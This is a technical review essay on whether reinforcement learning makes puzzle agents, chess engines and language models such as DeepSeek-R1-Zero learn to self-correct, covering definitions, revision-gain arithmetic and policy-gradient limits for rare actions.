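# Does Reinforcement Learning Produce Self-Correction in Any Architecture?

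## The systems compared and how they are trained

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by scoring its actions. The score is called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the program to make the choices that earned more reward more likely. Researchers have trained puzzle solvers, chess engines and language models this way, and have seen some of them replace a plan or a line of argument with a better one partway through a problem. A system self-corrects when it commits to something, abandons it because it is wrong and does better as a result, without anyone pointing out the error. The source of this behaviour is disputed. Reward might produce it in almost any network, or it might come from human text that already contains corrections, a search procedure that programmers wrote, or a design that runs the same computation several times.

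### Learning from reward

The textbook picture, which Kevin Murphy sets out in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), has an agent and an environment. The agent observes the state of the environment and picks an action according to its policy, a rule that gives each possible action a probability. The environment moves to a new state and a reward follows. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the sum of all the rewards still to come:

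$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, and any value below 1 makes later rewards count for less. In current systems the policy is a neural network, and training changes its weights, $\theta$.

One common way to change them is the policy gradient. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey of how these methods carry over to language models, give the direction of the update as

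$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t Q(S_t, A_t)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(A_t \mid S_t)\Big]$$

Here $\pi_\theta(A_t \mid S_t)$ is the probability of the action the agent took, and $Q$ is the expected return after taking it. The gradient term gives the direction in which to change the weights to make that action more likely, and $Q$ scales the update. Most algorithms first subtract an average from $Q$, so that actions that did better than usual become more likely and the rest become less likely. The formula has no separate term for planning, mistakes or revising a decision.

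The "model" in "model-free" is a model of the environment, so a model-free agent can still be a neural network. A model-based agent has an explicit way to predict the results of its actions, either learned from experience or supplied by its designers, and can use it to try out moves before making them. A model-free agent has no such component, and its training adjusts the policy directly from the results of its actions. Researchers long associated planning with model-based agents, so signs of planning in a model-free agent attracted attention.

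In pretraining, a language model learns to predict each token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it, by maximizing $\sum_t \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ over an enormous body of text. The correct answer at each position is the token that actually comes next. Supervised fine-tuning applies the same objective to a smaller, chosen set of examples, usually questions paired with good responses. Both methods train the model to reproduce the text it is given. If that text includes people noticing and fixing mistakes, a good predictor will learn to write such passages too, without any reward. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempt, with no example to copy. It often receives a single reward at the end, and the algorithm has to work out how much each of hundreds or thousands of separate choices contributed to it.

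### A puzzle agent, a chess engine and a language model

The simplest of the systems plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid onto targets. The player cannot pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the agent, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a recurrent network that processes each board several times before it moves. By design, it has no built-in search procedure or model of the game. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained a DRC on 900,000 levels for 250 million steps, and it then solved 97.3% of unseen levels. The agent receives a reward of 1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, a further 10 when all four boxes are in place, and −0.01 per step. Before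 discounting, solving a level in 40 steps gives a total reward of 13.6, while placing three boxes and getting the fourth stuck gives about 1.8 by the time limit. The agent learns from this reward alone. Because it produces no words, researchers have to look for changes of plan in its hidden state, the activations it carries from one step to the next. They do this with a probe, a simple classifier that learns to read one piece of information out of a network's activations.

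Chess engines of the AlphaZero family join a network to a search program. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, started AlphaZero from random weights and gave it the rules of the game but no human games. For any position $s$ the network outputs move probabilities $\mathbf{p}$ and an estimate $v$ of the final result. The search program uses both to explore possible continuations, and returns improved move probabilities $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. After each game of the engine against itself, training reduces the loss

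$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^\top \log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where $z$ is the result ($-1$, 0 or $+1$) and the last term merely keeps the weights small. The result of the game is the only reward here, and it reaches the move probabilities at one remove: the network learns to copy the search, and the search relies on value estimates that past results have shaped.

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine whose networks researchers have examined internally, is trained the same way, with volunteers' computers playing the games. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) report in *Chessformer* that versions with a newer network design have beaten Stockfish, the usual champion, in major computer tournaments. But they trained the network for those versions by supervised learning on stored self-play games, to predict each game's outcome and the moves the search had favoured. Such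 a network learned by imitating a system that was shaped by reward, so it is hard to use as evidence for any claim about what reward does to a network. Researchers can look for revision both in a chess engine's search, which may switch its preferred move as it runs, and inside its network, where the leading move may change from one layer to the next.

The third system, a language model, goes through by far the most training before reinforcement learning begins. Pretraining produces a base model. Many developers end pretraining with a stage called mid-training, which uses selected data that is often rich in mathematics, code and worked reasoning, and the result is still called a base model. The developer may then fine-tune the model on reasoning traces, which are the text a model writes before its final answer. After that, the developer uses reinforcement learning to reward the model for correct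 answers. Zero-RL skips the fine-tuning and applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model. The "zero" refers only to the missing fine-tuning stage, and the base model may already have seen many worked solutions, including their false starts.

The best-known case of zero-RL is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its developers took the base model DeepSeek-V3-Base and rewarded it for a correct final answer, checked by rule, and for setting out its reasoning and its answer in the required format. For each question they sampled 16 attempts and scored every attempt against the group:

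$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Suppose four of the 16 attempts are correct and all 16 are formatted properly. Each correct attempt scores about $+1.73$ and each wrong one about $-0.58$, and training makes every token of the correct attempts more likely, including any detours on the way to the answer. If all 16 fail in the same way, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing from the question. DeepSeek ran 10,400 training steps with 32 questions per step, or about 5.3 million attempts.

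DeepSeek-R1, the model most people have used, went through more stages of training than R1-Zero. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so the developers first fine-tuned R1 on thousands of examples of readable reasoning. They then alternated reinforcement learning with further fine-tuning, partly on the model's own best outputs. They also made smaller models by distillation, which means fine-tuning a small model on text that a larger one has written. A distilled model can show the same habits of reasoning as the larger model without having received any reward itself, so its revisions are weak evidence of what reward produces.

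For a language model, the state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and an action is the next token, which is only ever added to the end of the text. If the model changes course, the abandoned reasoning therefore stays in the text, followed by the new reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) observes that the new reasoning often starts with "wait" or "alternatively". This makes revisions much easier to find than in a Sokoban agent, although a written "wait" is weaker evidence than it looks, since a model can produce the word without changing course.

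| System | What it started with | What trains it | Where a revision would be visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC agent (Sokoban) | Random weights | Reward for boxes on targets, with a small charge per step | Hidden state, through a probe |
| AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero | Rules of chess, a hand-written search program and, in AlphaZero's case, random weights | Game results and the search's own move choices | The search's preferred move over time; the network's preferred move from layer to layer |
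| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | A base model pretrained on text | Reward for correct final answers and for format | The written reasoning trace |

R1-Zero and the Sokoban agent are both usually classified as model-free, and Yang and colleagues classify nearly all reinforcement learning on language models the same way. They add that one could equally regard the base model as a learned model of how language unfolds, in which case the training would look model-based. Although R1-Zero and the Sokoban agent share a label, they begin training very differently.

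The three systems do share an ability to use extra test-time compute, meaning computation spent while solving a problem rather than during training. A chess engine can search for longer before it moves, and Silver and colleagues found that AlphaZero gained more from additional time than Stockfish did. A language model can write a longer trace. R1-Zero's traces grew steadily longer over training, though it was not rewarded for length. Experimenters give the Sokoban agent extra thinking steps, during which it sees the same board again and its chosen moves are not carried out. Guez and colleagues treated the ability to benefit from extra time as one of three signs of planning, along with coping with unfamiliar levels and learning from little data. A system can revise its first choice only if it has computation left after making it.

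### Where the question comes from

In April 2025 Bush and colleagues reported that their Sokoban agent forms plans internally and sometimes changes them. In one example, the probe shows a short, obvious route for a box and then, once that route proves impossible, a longer one that works. In another, the agent changes which target it means a box for. In their introduction, they compare this with the similar self-correction they say DeepSeek-R1 shows in its "aha moments". The phrase comes from DeepSeek's report, which uses it for an intermediate version of R1-Zero that stopped partway through an algebra problem to go back over its steps.

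The comparison is a two-sentence analogy, and Bush and colleagues ran no experiments on language models. They also tested a few other networks and a second game, but still wrote that whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment "remains unanswered". The analogy is suggestive, though, because a small recurrent network never trained on text and a very large language model appear to do the same sort of thing, and the obvious feature they share is training by reward. This makes it easy to infer the generality claim, which holds that reward pressure tends to produce self-correction in any architecture.

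One explanation for the resemblance is optimisation pressure. When reward depends on the final answer and first guesses are often wrong, a system that drops bad guesses will get more reward than one that keeps them, so training should favour whatever mechanism drops them. *DeepSeek-R1* explains its own results this way, reporting that the developers did not teach the model how to solve problems but simply gave it "the right incentives", from which it developed its strategies.

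Under the rival explanation, inherited priors, the systems could already revise before they received any reward, and reward made revision more frequent or better targeted. A base model could have learned to revise from human writing. AlphaZero's search reconsiders moves because programmers wrote it to, and a DRC processes each board repeatedly because its designers built it that way.

The two explanations can both be partly true, and the balance may differ between systems, but they lead to different expectations. If revision comes mainly from optimisation pressure, it should appear in networks that start from random weights, be absent early in training and grow as reward accumulates. If it is mainly inherited, base models should already revise before any reinforcement learning, and changing the base model should change the outcome even when the reward stays the same. The Sokoban agent is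 the cleaner test because it cannot have inherited anything from text, though its repeated passes over the board could be a source of revision. For R1-Zero, inheritance from text has to be ruled out first.

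## What counts as self-correction

Researchers use "self-correction" to mean quite different things. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) defines intrinsic self-correction as a language model fixing its answer using only its own abilities. The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines self-correction more broadly as any refinement of a response while the model is solving a problem, even if a search engine or a code interpreter exposed the mistake. The narrow definition better fits the claim that reinforcement learning produces self-correction in any architecture, because a system that learns of its error from outside may be good at repairing it but did not detect it.

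The narrow sense comes down to five tests:

1. Commitment: the system had settled on an answer, a move or a plan.
2. Reversal: it gave that up for a different one.
3. Error: the reversal depended on the first choice being wrong.
4. Influence: the new choice drives what the system finally does.
5. Benefit: on average, the system does better with its revisions than without them.

A single episode can pass the commitment and reversal tests, but the error and benefit tests require many episodes, because a lucky change in one episode looks the same as an informed one.

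### Commitment and reversal

A practical way to find a system's commitment is to ask what it would do if it were stopped now. A chess program would play the move it currently rates highest. To find a language model's commitment, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, 2025) cut the reasoning trace short, add the words "The final result is" and record the answer. For a Sokoban agent, a probe reveals the commitment.

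A brief lead for one answer is weak evidence that a model has settled on it. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (Cui and Ye, 2026) studies a language model that runs the same block of layers many times before it outputs anything, and records the model's leading answer after every pass. The paper counts a reversal only if one of four options leads for at least three passes in a row, another option later does the same, and that second option is the final answer. Three is an arbitrary number, but without some threshold a study will count noise between nearly equal options as reversals.

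Gradual refinement does not meet the commitment test, because a system that makes a sketchy plan longer and more accurate never gives up anything definite. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, saw plans improve in this way when their agent had extra thinking steps. They also saw it plan one route for a box and later take another, which looks like a reversal. They found no sign that the agent held several plans at once and compared their values, which they require for a process to count as search. Self-correction requires less, since a system can drop one plan and then form another without ever holding both.

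Checking a result is verification, and it becomes revision only if the system then changes course. The labelling instructions in *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) separate the two within a single episode, counting the check as verification and the pivot after a failed check as backtracking. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, instead mark every point in a trace where the model reaches a candidate answer and compare each answer with the one before it. They call a passage confirmatory if both answers are right or the model repeats the same wrong answer, and over 90% of the passages they classified were confirmatory. They call it corrective only if the answer changes from wrong to right. Changing from a right answer to a wrong one, or from one wrong answer to another, is still revision.

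Backtracking is a kind of revision that returns to an earlier point and continues differently from there. A student who crosses out 12 and writes 14 has revised an answer, but one who goes back three lines and tries a different substitution has backtracked. Published counts often use a looser rule. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) defines backtracking as explicitly revising an approach after detecting an error, and uses another language model to find examples in the text. Such a labeller can identify where the model rejected an approach but often can't determine whether the approach was wrong, so the count mostly measures reversals.

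### Did the error make the difference?

A system can change its wrong answers more often than its right ones without using its first answer, so comparing how often it changes each is not a reliable test of whether it detects its errors.

A model can appear to correct its mistakes when it is only answering again from scratch. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, discards its answers, and tries again. It has a 90% chance of getting each of 50 easy questions right and a 50% chance on each of the other 50. It will get about 70 right in the first round. In the second, about 17 of the 30 wrong answers will become right (57%), and about 17 of the 70 right answers will become wrong (24%). Those rates look like self-correction, but the total score hasn't changed and the first answers had no effect on the second. A convincing test of self-correction has to show an effect that answering again from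 scratch would not produce.

*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) compared revising an answer with answering again from scratch. Five language models from 2024 and early 2025 answered 709 multiple-choice mathematics questions, then were shown each question again with their earlier answer, which they could keep or change. For four of the models, revising did no better than answering from scratch, and for the fifth it did slightly worse. Human annotators under the same conditions improved from 83% to 88% on average. *Reflective Confidence* (2025), by contrast, found an advantage for reflection. When a model's confidence dropped partway through a solution, one version of the method prompted it to reflect, and another restarted it from the previous sentence. Prompted reflection rescued more solutions, so the content of the reflection mattered in that case, although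 the method, rather than the model, triggered the reflection and supplied the prompt.

Outside feedback can also make a system look sensitive to its own errors. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, GPT-3.5's accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 75.9% to 84.3% when the experimenters used the answer key to stop it revising correct answers. Without the key, accuracy fell to 75.1% after one round of revision and 74.7% after two. A failed software test is similar feedback, so a model that rewrites its code in response is repairing it. It would be self-correction if the model worked out unaided that its code would crash on an empty list. In Sokoban, thinking steps remove most of this problem because they give the agent no new evidence that its plan was bad.

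### Does the new choice drive the output?

A model can write out a perfectly good correction that has no effect on its answer. To detect this, Zhao and colleagues slightly alter the numbers in one step of a trace and measure how far the probability of the model's original final answer moves. They do this once with the earlier steps intact, to see whether the answer needs the step, and once with the earlier steps altered too, to see whether the step can support the answer without them. The score for a step $s$ is the average size of the two changes:

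$$\text{TTS}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(|\Delta_{\text{intact}}| + |\Delta_{\text{altered}}|\right)$$

In one example, the trace contains a correct self-check, but when researchers corrupt the numbers before it, the model ignores the check and gives a wrong answer. The formula drops the signs, so it measures only how much a step influences the model, and a misleading step can score as high as a helpful one. For a network that writes nothing, the equivalent test is to edit the plan researchers have found in its hidden state and see whether the agent moves differently.

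A system can also find a better option and fail to adopt it. *AhaPro* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tracked eleven recent models on 400 picture puzzles, recording the candidate answer, the evidence for it and whether the two were consistent. Individual models failed to adopt between 7.7% and 60.2% of the improvements that appeared in their traces. Doubao 2.1 Pro had the highest rate, failing to adopt 653 of 1,084.

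### The net gain from revising

Let $a$ be the share of answers that are right at first, $f$ the chance that revision fixes a wrong answer, and $b$ the chance that it breaks a right one. After revision, the right answers are the wrong ones that the system fixed, $(1-a)f$, plus the right ones that it left right, $a(1-b)$. Subtracting the original share $a$ leaves

$$\text{net gain} = (1-a)f - ab$$

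*Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) gave an early version of this decomposition. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, stresses that the decomposition is an accounting identity, so it holds exactly for any set of before-and-after results.

Two hypothetical systems each revise 30 answers out of 100. The first initially gets 40 right. It then corrects 24 of its 60 wrong answers (40%), makes 4 of its 40 right answers wrong (10%), and replaces two wrong answers with other wrong answers. Its score rises from 40 to 60, a net gain of $0.6 \times 0.4 - 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.20$.

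The second system gets 80 right at first. It fixes 8 of its 20 wrong answers, again 40%, but breaks 20 of its 80 right ones (25%). It also swaps two wrong answers for other wrong ones. The net gain is $0.2 \times 0.4 - 0.8 \times 0.25 = -0.12$, so its score falls from 80 to 68. Even at the first system's break rate of 10%, it would have broken eight answers, as many as it fixed, because a system that starts out mostly right has more right answers to break than wrong ones to fix.

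Revision raises accuracy only if $f/b$ is greater than $a/(1-a)$. Reitich calculates that this threshold is 3 at 75% initial accuracy and 19 at 95%. At 90% it is 9. *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026) notes that, on questions with two possible answers, a model at that accuracy would therefore still lose accuracy if it were twice as likely to revise a wrong answer as a right one. Sampling a new answer always gives a ratio exactly at the threshold, so the model that tried its 100 questions again gained nothing.

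In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) asked 29 language models to reconsider their answers. Guo and colleagues instead compared the first and last answers within a single trace, where the model made any revisions without being asked.

| Model and task | Right at first | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers broken | Net change (points) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, school mathematics | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | +25.5 | Zhang |
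| Llama-3.1-70B, yes/no reading questions | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | −1.1 | Zhang |
| Kimi K3, picture puzzles | 52.5% | 11.8% | 5.3% | +2.8 | Guo and colleagues |
| Doubao 2.1 Pro, picture puzzles | 85.6% | 15.8% | 1.8% | +0.8 | Guo and colleagues |

The two Llama models corrected the same share of their wrong answers. The larger one changed far fewer of its right answers to wrong ones, but its accuracy still fell because it started at 89% and had few wrong answers to correct. Doubao had better rates than Kimi on both measures but gained less accuracy because it also started higher.

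There is some reason to doubt the 25-point gain in the first row, because the initial score of 17.4% is oddly low for that model. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured 39.7% on the same test for its base version, which had no training in following instructions. Formatting may be the cause. Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, point out that an automatic grader marks an answer wrong if it cannot read it, so a second attempt that gives the same answer in a readable format looks like a correction. In a small test of two very large models, they measured gains of up to 27.5 points, and none of the net change came from questions where the grader could read both answers. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 corrected only five answers in a late check, all by fixing their formatting.

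A poor first attempt can also make self-correction look more effective than it is. On a constrained writing task, self-correction raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1 with the prompts from an earlier paper. When Huang and colleagues gave the model fuller instructions at the start, its first attempts scored 81.8 and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1. Training can make first attempts worse too. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) trained small models on records of a search program's steps, and the models learned to copy its wrong turns as well as its recoveries.

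Accuracy also has to be compared before and after on the same problems. Cui and Ye report 34% higher accuracy on runs where their model reversed itself than on runs where it did not, but the two sets of runs may have involved different kinds of question. They also report that 52% of reversals ended on the right answer, which helps estimate $f$, but their breakdown of abandoned answers lists only wrong options, so it gives no figure for $b$.

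To count as self-correction, the result only has to be better than the system's own first choice. Self-correction doesn't have to be the best use of the extra computation, and whether it is varies by task. With equal test-time compute, the backtracking models of Qin and colleagues did better on Sudoku than models that made several independent attempts, but worse on Countdown, a number puzzle. In both games, a checker picked out any correct attempt.

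### Four hard cases

When an agent walks in a circle before acting, this counts as self-correction only if a probe finds one definite plan before the circle and a different one after it. The circle gives the network more time to compute, but returning to the same square is not itself a change of plan.

A change in a network's favoured answer between layers is a reversal, and it affects the output if the new answer is still favoured at the last layer. It is less clear whether the network was ever committed to the earlier answer, or whether the later one is more often right.

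If a model writes "wait" in its trace and then confirms its answer, that is verification rather than self-correction. The check may still be worthwhile, but the tests that come after reversal don't apply.

*A search program changes its preferred move.* If its time had run out earlier, it would have played the old move. Extra time can affect its play only through switches like this, so if it wins more games with more time, the switches help on average. Determining whether a particular old move was a mistake requires a stronger engine.

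| Case | Commitment | Reversal | Error | Influence | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking in a circle | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| Flip between layers | Undecided | Passes | Undecided | Passes if the flip lasts | Undecided |
| "Wait", then the same answer | Passes | Fails | Does not arise | Does not arise | Does not arise |
| Search switches move | Passes | Passes | Undecided for one switch | Passes if it plays the new move | Passes if more time wins more games |

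### Why a count of revisions is not enough

The argument from optimisation pressure covers only reversals that respond to an error, change the output and improve the result. If reinforcement learning doubles the number of revisions in a model's traces, but the extra ones are random changes or text that doesn't affect the final answer, something else must explain the increase. The training method itself may be the cause, since DeepSeek's method reinforces a pointless "wait" in a correct solution along with the steps that led to the answer.

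Reflective words and response length are crude measures of self-correction. Zeng and colleagues found that words associated with reflection correlate only weakly with actual checking and backtracking. Longer responses don't necessarily contain more self-correction either. Mistral-7B, one of their models, produced long outputs during training that were gibberish in several languages.

A drop in the number of corrected answers also doesn't show that a model has become worse at correcting itself. If training raises a model's initial accuracy from 40% to 80% and it still fixes 40% of its wrong answers, the number of fixes per 100 problems falls from 24 to 8. A study therefore has to measure the fix and break rates separately, both before and after training.

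Passing all five tests does not show that reward produced the self-correction. A chess program can pass them with a hand-written evaluation function. To attribute self-correction to reward, one would also have to show that the same system, with the same design and starting weights, corrected itself less before it received any reward.

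## Why reward might produce self-correction, and when it cannot

The generality claim rests on optimisation pressure, the idea that reward favours whatever makes a system drop its bad first choices. Nothing in that idea depends on the kind of network, but it needs five premises:

1. The task punishes wrong early commitments. This is false if a system that always kept its first choice would earn just as much, because its first choices are nearly always right or because its mistakes cost nothing.
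2. Further computation can reveal the mistake. This is false if extra time, with no new information, leaves the system no better at telling its wrong choices from its right ones. A model that has memorised the wrong date for a battle will not find the right one by thinking for longer.
3. The system can hold a commitment and undo it. This is false if it has to act the moment it chooses, or if nothing it computes later can override the earlier choice.
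4. Revising earns more than it costs. This is false if blocking the revisions leaves the system's reward the same or raises it.
5. Training can find the behaviour. This is false if revising would earn more, which researchers could check by fine-tuning a copy of the system to do it, but reward alone never makes it common.

The first two premises are mostly about the task. Sokoban satisfies the first, since one bad push can lose the level. The other three depend on the system, so "in any architecture" is the part of the claim most open to doubt.

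### When an extra step of thought pays

Revising takes time, and both discounting and Sokoban's per-step penalty favor faster solutions. In *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, Hanna and Corrado (2025) analyze the effect of discounting. In their model, an agent can either act on the world or take a "thought action", which changes only its internal state and earns no reward. They prove that the best possible policy never takes a thought action, because the agent could immediately do whatever it would do after thinking and collect the reward sooner.

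Thinking can still pay for an agent that is partway through training. Let $v(s,\tau)$ be the return the agent expects in situation $s$ with internal state $\tau$, and suppose a thought changes $\tau$ to $\tau'$. A step of policy improvement will pick the thought only if

$$\gamma\, v(s,\tau') > v(s,\tau)$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, the thought has to improve the agent's prospects by more than 11%. Hanna and Corrado's example is a corridor of ten squares with the goal at the right-hand end. The untrained agent walks left in one internal state and right in the other. After one round of training, it switches state and then walks to the goal. By the tenth round, it walks right immediately, without switching state. Training with the same reward first produced the thinking and then removed it, so a fall in revision late in training would not by itself be evidence against the generality claim.

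The inequality also requires that the agent already behave better in the second internal state. Hanna and Corrado tested this on a small grid, where an agent earned a reward only if it visited the bottom-right corner and then the top-left one. Some agents had first learned by imitation to head for one corner after outputting the letter A and for the other after outputting B. The letters had no effect on the grid. When trained with reward, these agents learned the two-part task fastest, by outputting A, walking, outputting B and walking again. Agents with the same pretraining but no access to the letters learned more slowly. Agents that started from random weights learned nothing, with or without the letters. This is a toy problem, but it clearly shows reward failing to produce a useful kind of thinking from scratch.

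Their evidence from language models is weaker. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy at adding five four-digit numbers rose from 5% to 96% when the prompt included the partial sums. The experimenters supplied those sums, so the result shows that good intermediate steps help a model, but not whether the model would produce them itself.

### A rare move gets almost no gradient

Suppose that at some point in a solution a model either revises, with probability $p$, or carries on. Let $D$ be the expected reward if it revises minus the expected reward if it carries on. The model sets $p$ through a logit $\theta$, an unbounded score that it converts into a probability by $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. Expected reward $J$ changes by $D$ for each unit of $p$, and $p$ changes by $p(1-p)$ for each unit of $\theta$, so

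$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = p(1-p)D$$

*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) gives a general version of this formula for any number of actions. The general version also multiplies by how often the system reaches the situation, so the gradient is even smaller if the system seldom gets the chance to revise.

| | $p = 0.05$ | $p = 0.000001$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient on the logit | $0.0475D$ | about $0.000001D$ |
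| Average number of samples to see the move once | 20 | 1,000,000 |
| Samples for a 95% chance of seeing it | 59 | about 3 million |
| Chance that a group of 16 attempts contains it | 56% | 0.0016% |

The gradient is about 47,500 times smaller for a move with a probability of one in a million than for one with a probability of 0.05. With one opportunity per attempt, the rarer move would occur about five times in a training run as long as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's, compared with about 266,000 times for the more common move.

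Rarity also slows learning in a second way, because a small step in $\theta$ changes $p$ by only $p(1-p)$ times as much. While $p$ is small, its growth per update is therefore roughly proportional to $p^2$. Even with exact gradients and the same $D$, the rarer move would take about 40,000 times as long to reach a probability of one half. A general guarantee is also weak for rare actions. According to *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020), the shortfall in reward after $t$ updates is at most $5/(tc^2)$, where $c$ is the lowest probability the best action has had so far. Training may do better than this upper limit, but for a very rare action the limit guarantees almost nothing.

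$D$ also depends on what the model usually writes after "wait". If the model is as likely to cast doubt on a correct line as on a wrong one, $D$ may be negative, and by the same formula, revision will become rarer.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula describes a plain policy gradient with a separate logit for each situation, and real training differs on both counts. DeepSeek's training method, GRPO, divides each attempt's score by the standard deviation of its group. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that when $k$ of $G$ attempts succeed and rewards are 0 or 1, this makes the update proportional to

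$$\sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

Without the division, the update is proportional to $\sigma^2$, which is smaller. For one success in 16, the value is 0.24 with the division and 0.06 without it, so the division makes a lone success count about four times as much. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a factor of nearly 3 for groups of 8 and up to 10 for groups of 64 to 128.

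However, a group in which every attempt fails still provides no learning signal. If each attempt succeeds with probability $q$, all $G$ attempts in a group have the same outcome with probability $q^G + (1-q)^G$. With 16 attempts, this happens in 44% of groups at $q = 0.05$ and in practically all of them at $q = 10^{-6}$. Normalisation gives a rare success more weight but does not make success more likely to occur in the first place.

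The assumption of separate logits probably matters more. A language model computes the scores of all possible next words from one shared internal representation, and words with similar uses, such as "wait" and "actually", are likely to have similar places in it. An update that raises the score of one should then tend to raise the scores of the others. So the relevant $p$ is closer to the combined probability of every way of revising than to the probability of one word. A model that hardly ever writes "wait" before training, but writes "let me check that" one time in 20, may belong in the left-hand column of the table. Researchers would have to measure how far an update spreads between related phrases in each model.

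Training can also make rare words less likely. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, tracked words such as "wait", "however" and "perhaps" through GRPO training. The model gradually stopped using these words where they had low probability, and they remained mainly where it was already likely to write them. GRPO lowers the probability of every token in a failed attempt, including a sensible "wait" that came too late to correct the answer. When the researchers protected plausible low-probability tokens from this penalty, the model averaged 60.17% on five mathematics benchmarks, an improvement of 2.66% over earlier methods.

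A useful revision also takes several steps. Suppose a model must doubt the line with the mistake, go back to it, find a better route, and finish that route correctly, and that it has a one-in-ten chance of doing each step once it has done the one before. It will complete the whole sequence about once in 10,000 attempts. Agarwal and colleagues construct a chain of decisions in which even the exact gradient shrinks exponentially with the length of the chain. If a policy never reaches a reward, its gradient is zero no matter how bad the policy is.

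Rarity slows some training methods much less. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) trained models to say whether a string of bits has an even or odd number of ones. A share $p$ of the training examples worked through the string bit by bit, and the rest gave only the answer. The models learned to produce both kinds of response. Their long responses were always right, while the short ones were guesses and right half the time. If each round of training fits the model only to its correct attempts, the odds of a long response, $p/(1-p)$, double each round. Once $p$ passes one third, the model's most likely response is a long, correct one. That takes 4 rounds if $p$ starts at 0.05 and 19 if it starts at one in a million, a far smaller gap than 40,000 to 1. But each round needs enough samples to include some long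 responses, so the first round would still take millions of attempts in the rarer case. The proof therefore requires that worked examples not become exponentially rare as the strings get longer. Reward here made the models work step by step more often, which they had already learned to do from examples, and this involved no correction.

### Written revisions and hidden ones

A language model has to write a revision before training can reward it. The model samples each token, and gradients cannot pass through a sampled value (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015, *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs*). Training therefore has to use the probability the model gave to the text it wrote and the reward that followed.

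The hidden state of a recurrent network such as the Sokoban agent involves no sampling between one pass and the next. On pass $k$ it computes $h_k = f_\theta(h_{k-1}, x)$ from the board $x$ and its previous state, and after $N$ passes it gives each move $a$ a probability. The chain rule then runs back through all the passes:

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid h_N) = \sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{\partial \log \pi_\theta(a \mid h_N)}{\partial h_N}\,\frac{\partial h_N}{\partial h_k}\,\frac{\partial f_\theta(h_{k-1}, x)}{\partial \theta}$$

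(A further term covers the weights that turn the last state into a move.) Each term measures how a small change to the computation on one pass would have altered the probability of the move. The network therefore doesn't have to find a complete revision by chance. If a slight change in the weights weakens a bad plan between the second and third passes, a good move may become slightly more likely, and later updates can build on that change.

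This would explain how a small network could learn to revise plans from random weights while a language model had to begin with some tendency to revise. But it is a hypothesis, and there are reasons to doubt it. The Sokoban agent still samples its moves, and if it never got a box onto a target, the gradients through its hidden state would have no success to reinforce. Gradients also follow small improvements, so they may not lead to revision if a partial revision is worse than none. The contrast is also one of degree, because the layers of a language model are differentiable too. Only the choice of token blocks the gradients, so reward could in principle teach a language model to reconsider internally before it writes anything.

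Hanna and Corrado similarly distinguish thinking as an action the policy selects from thinking as computation inside the policy, and they place the Sokoban agent in the second category. Their theorems cover only thinking as an action.

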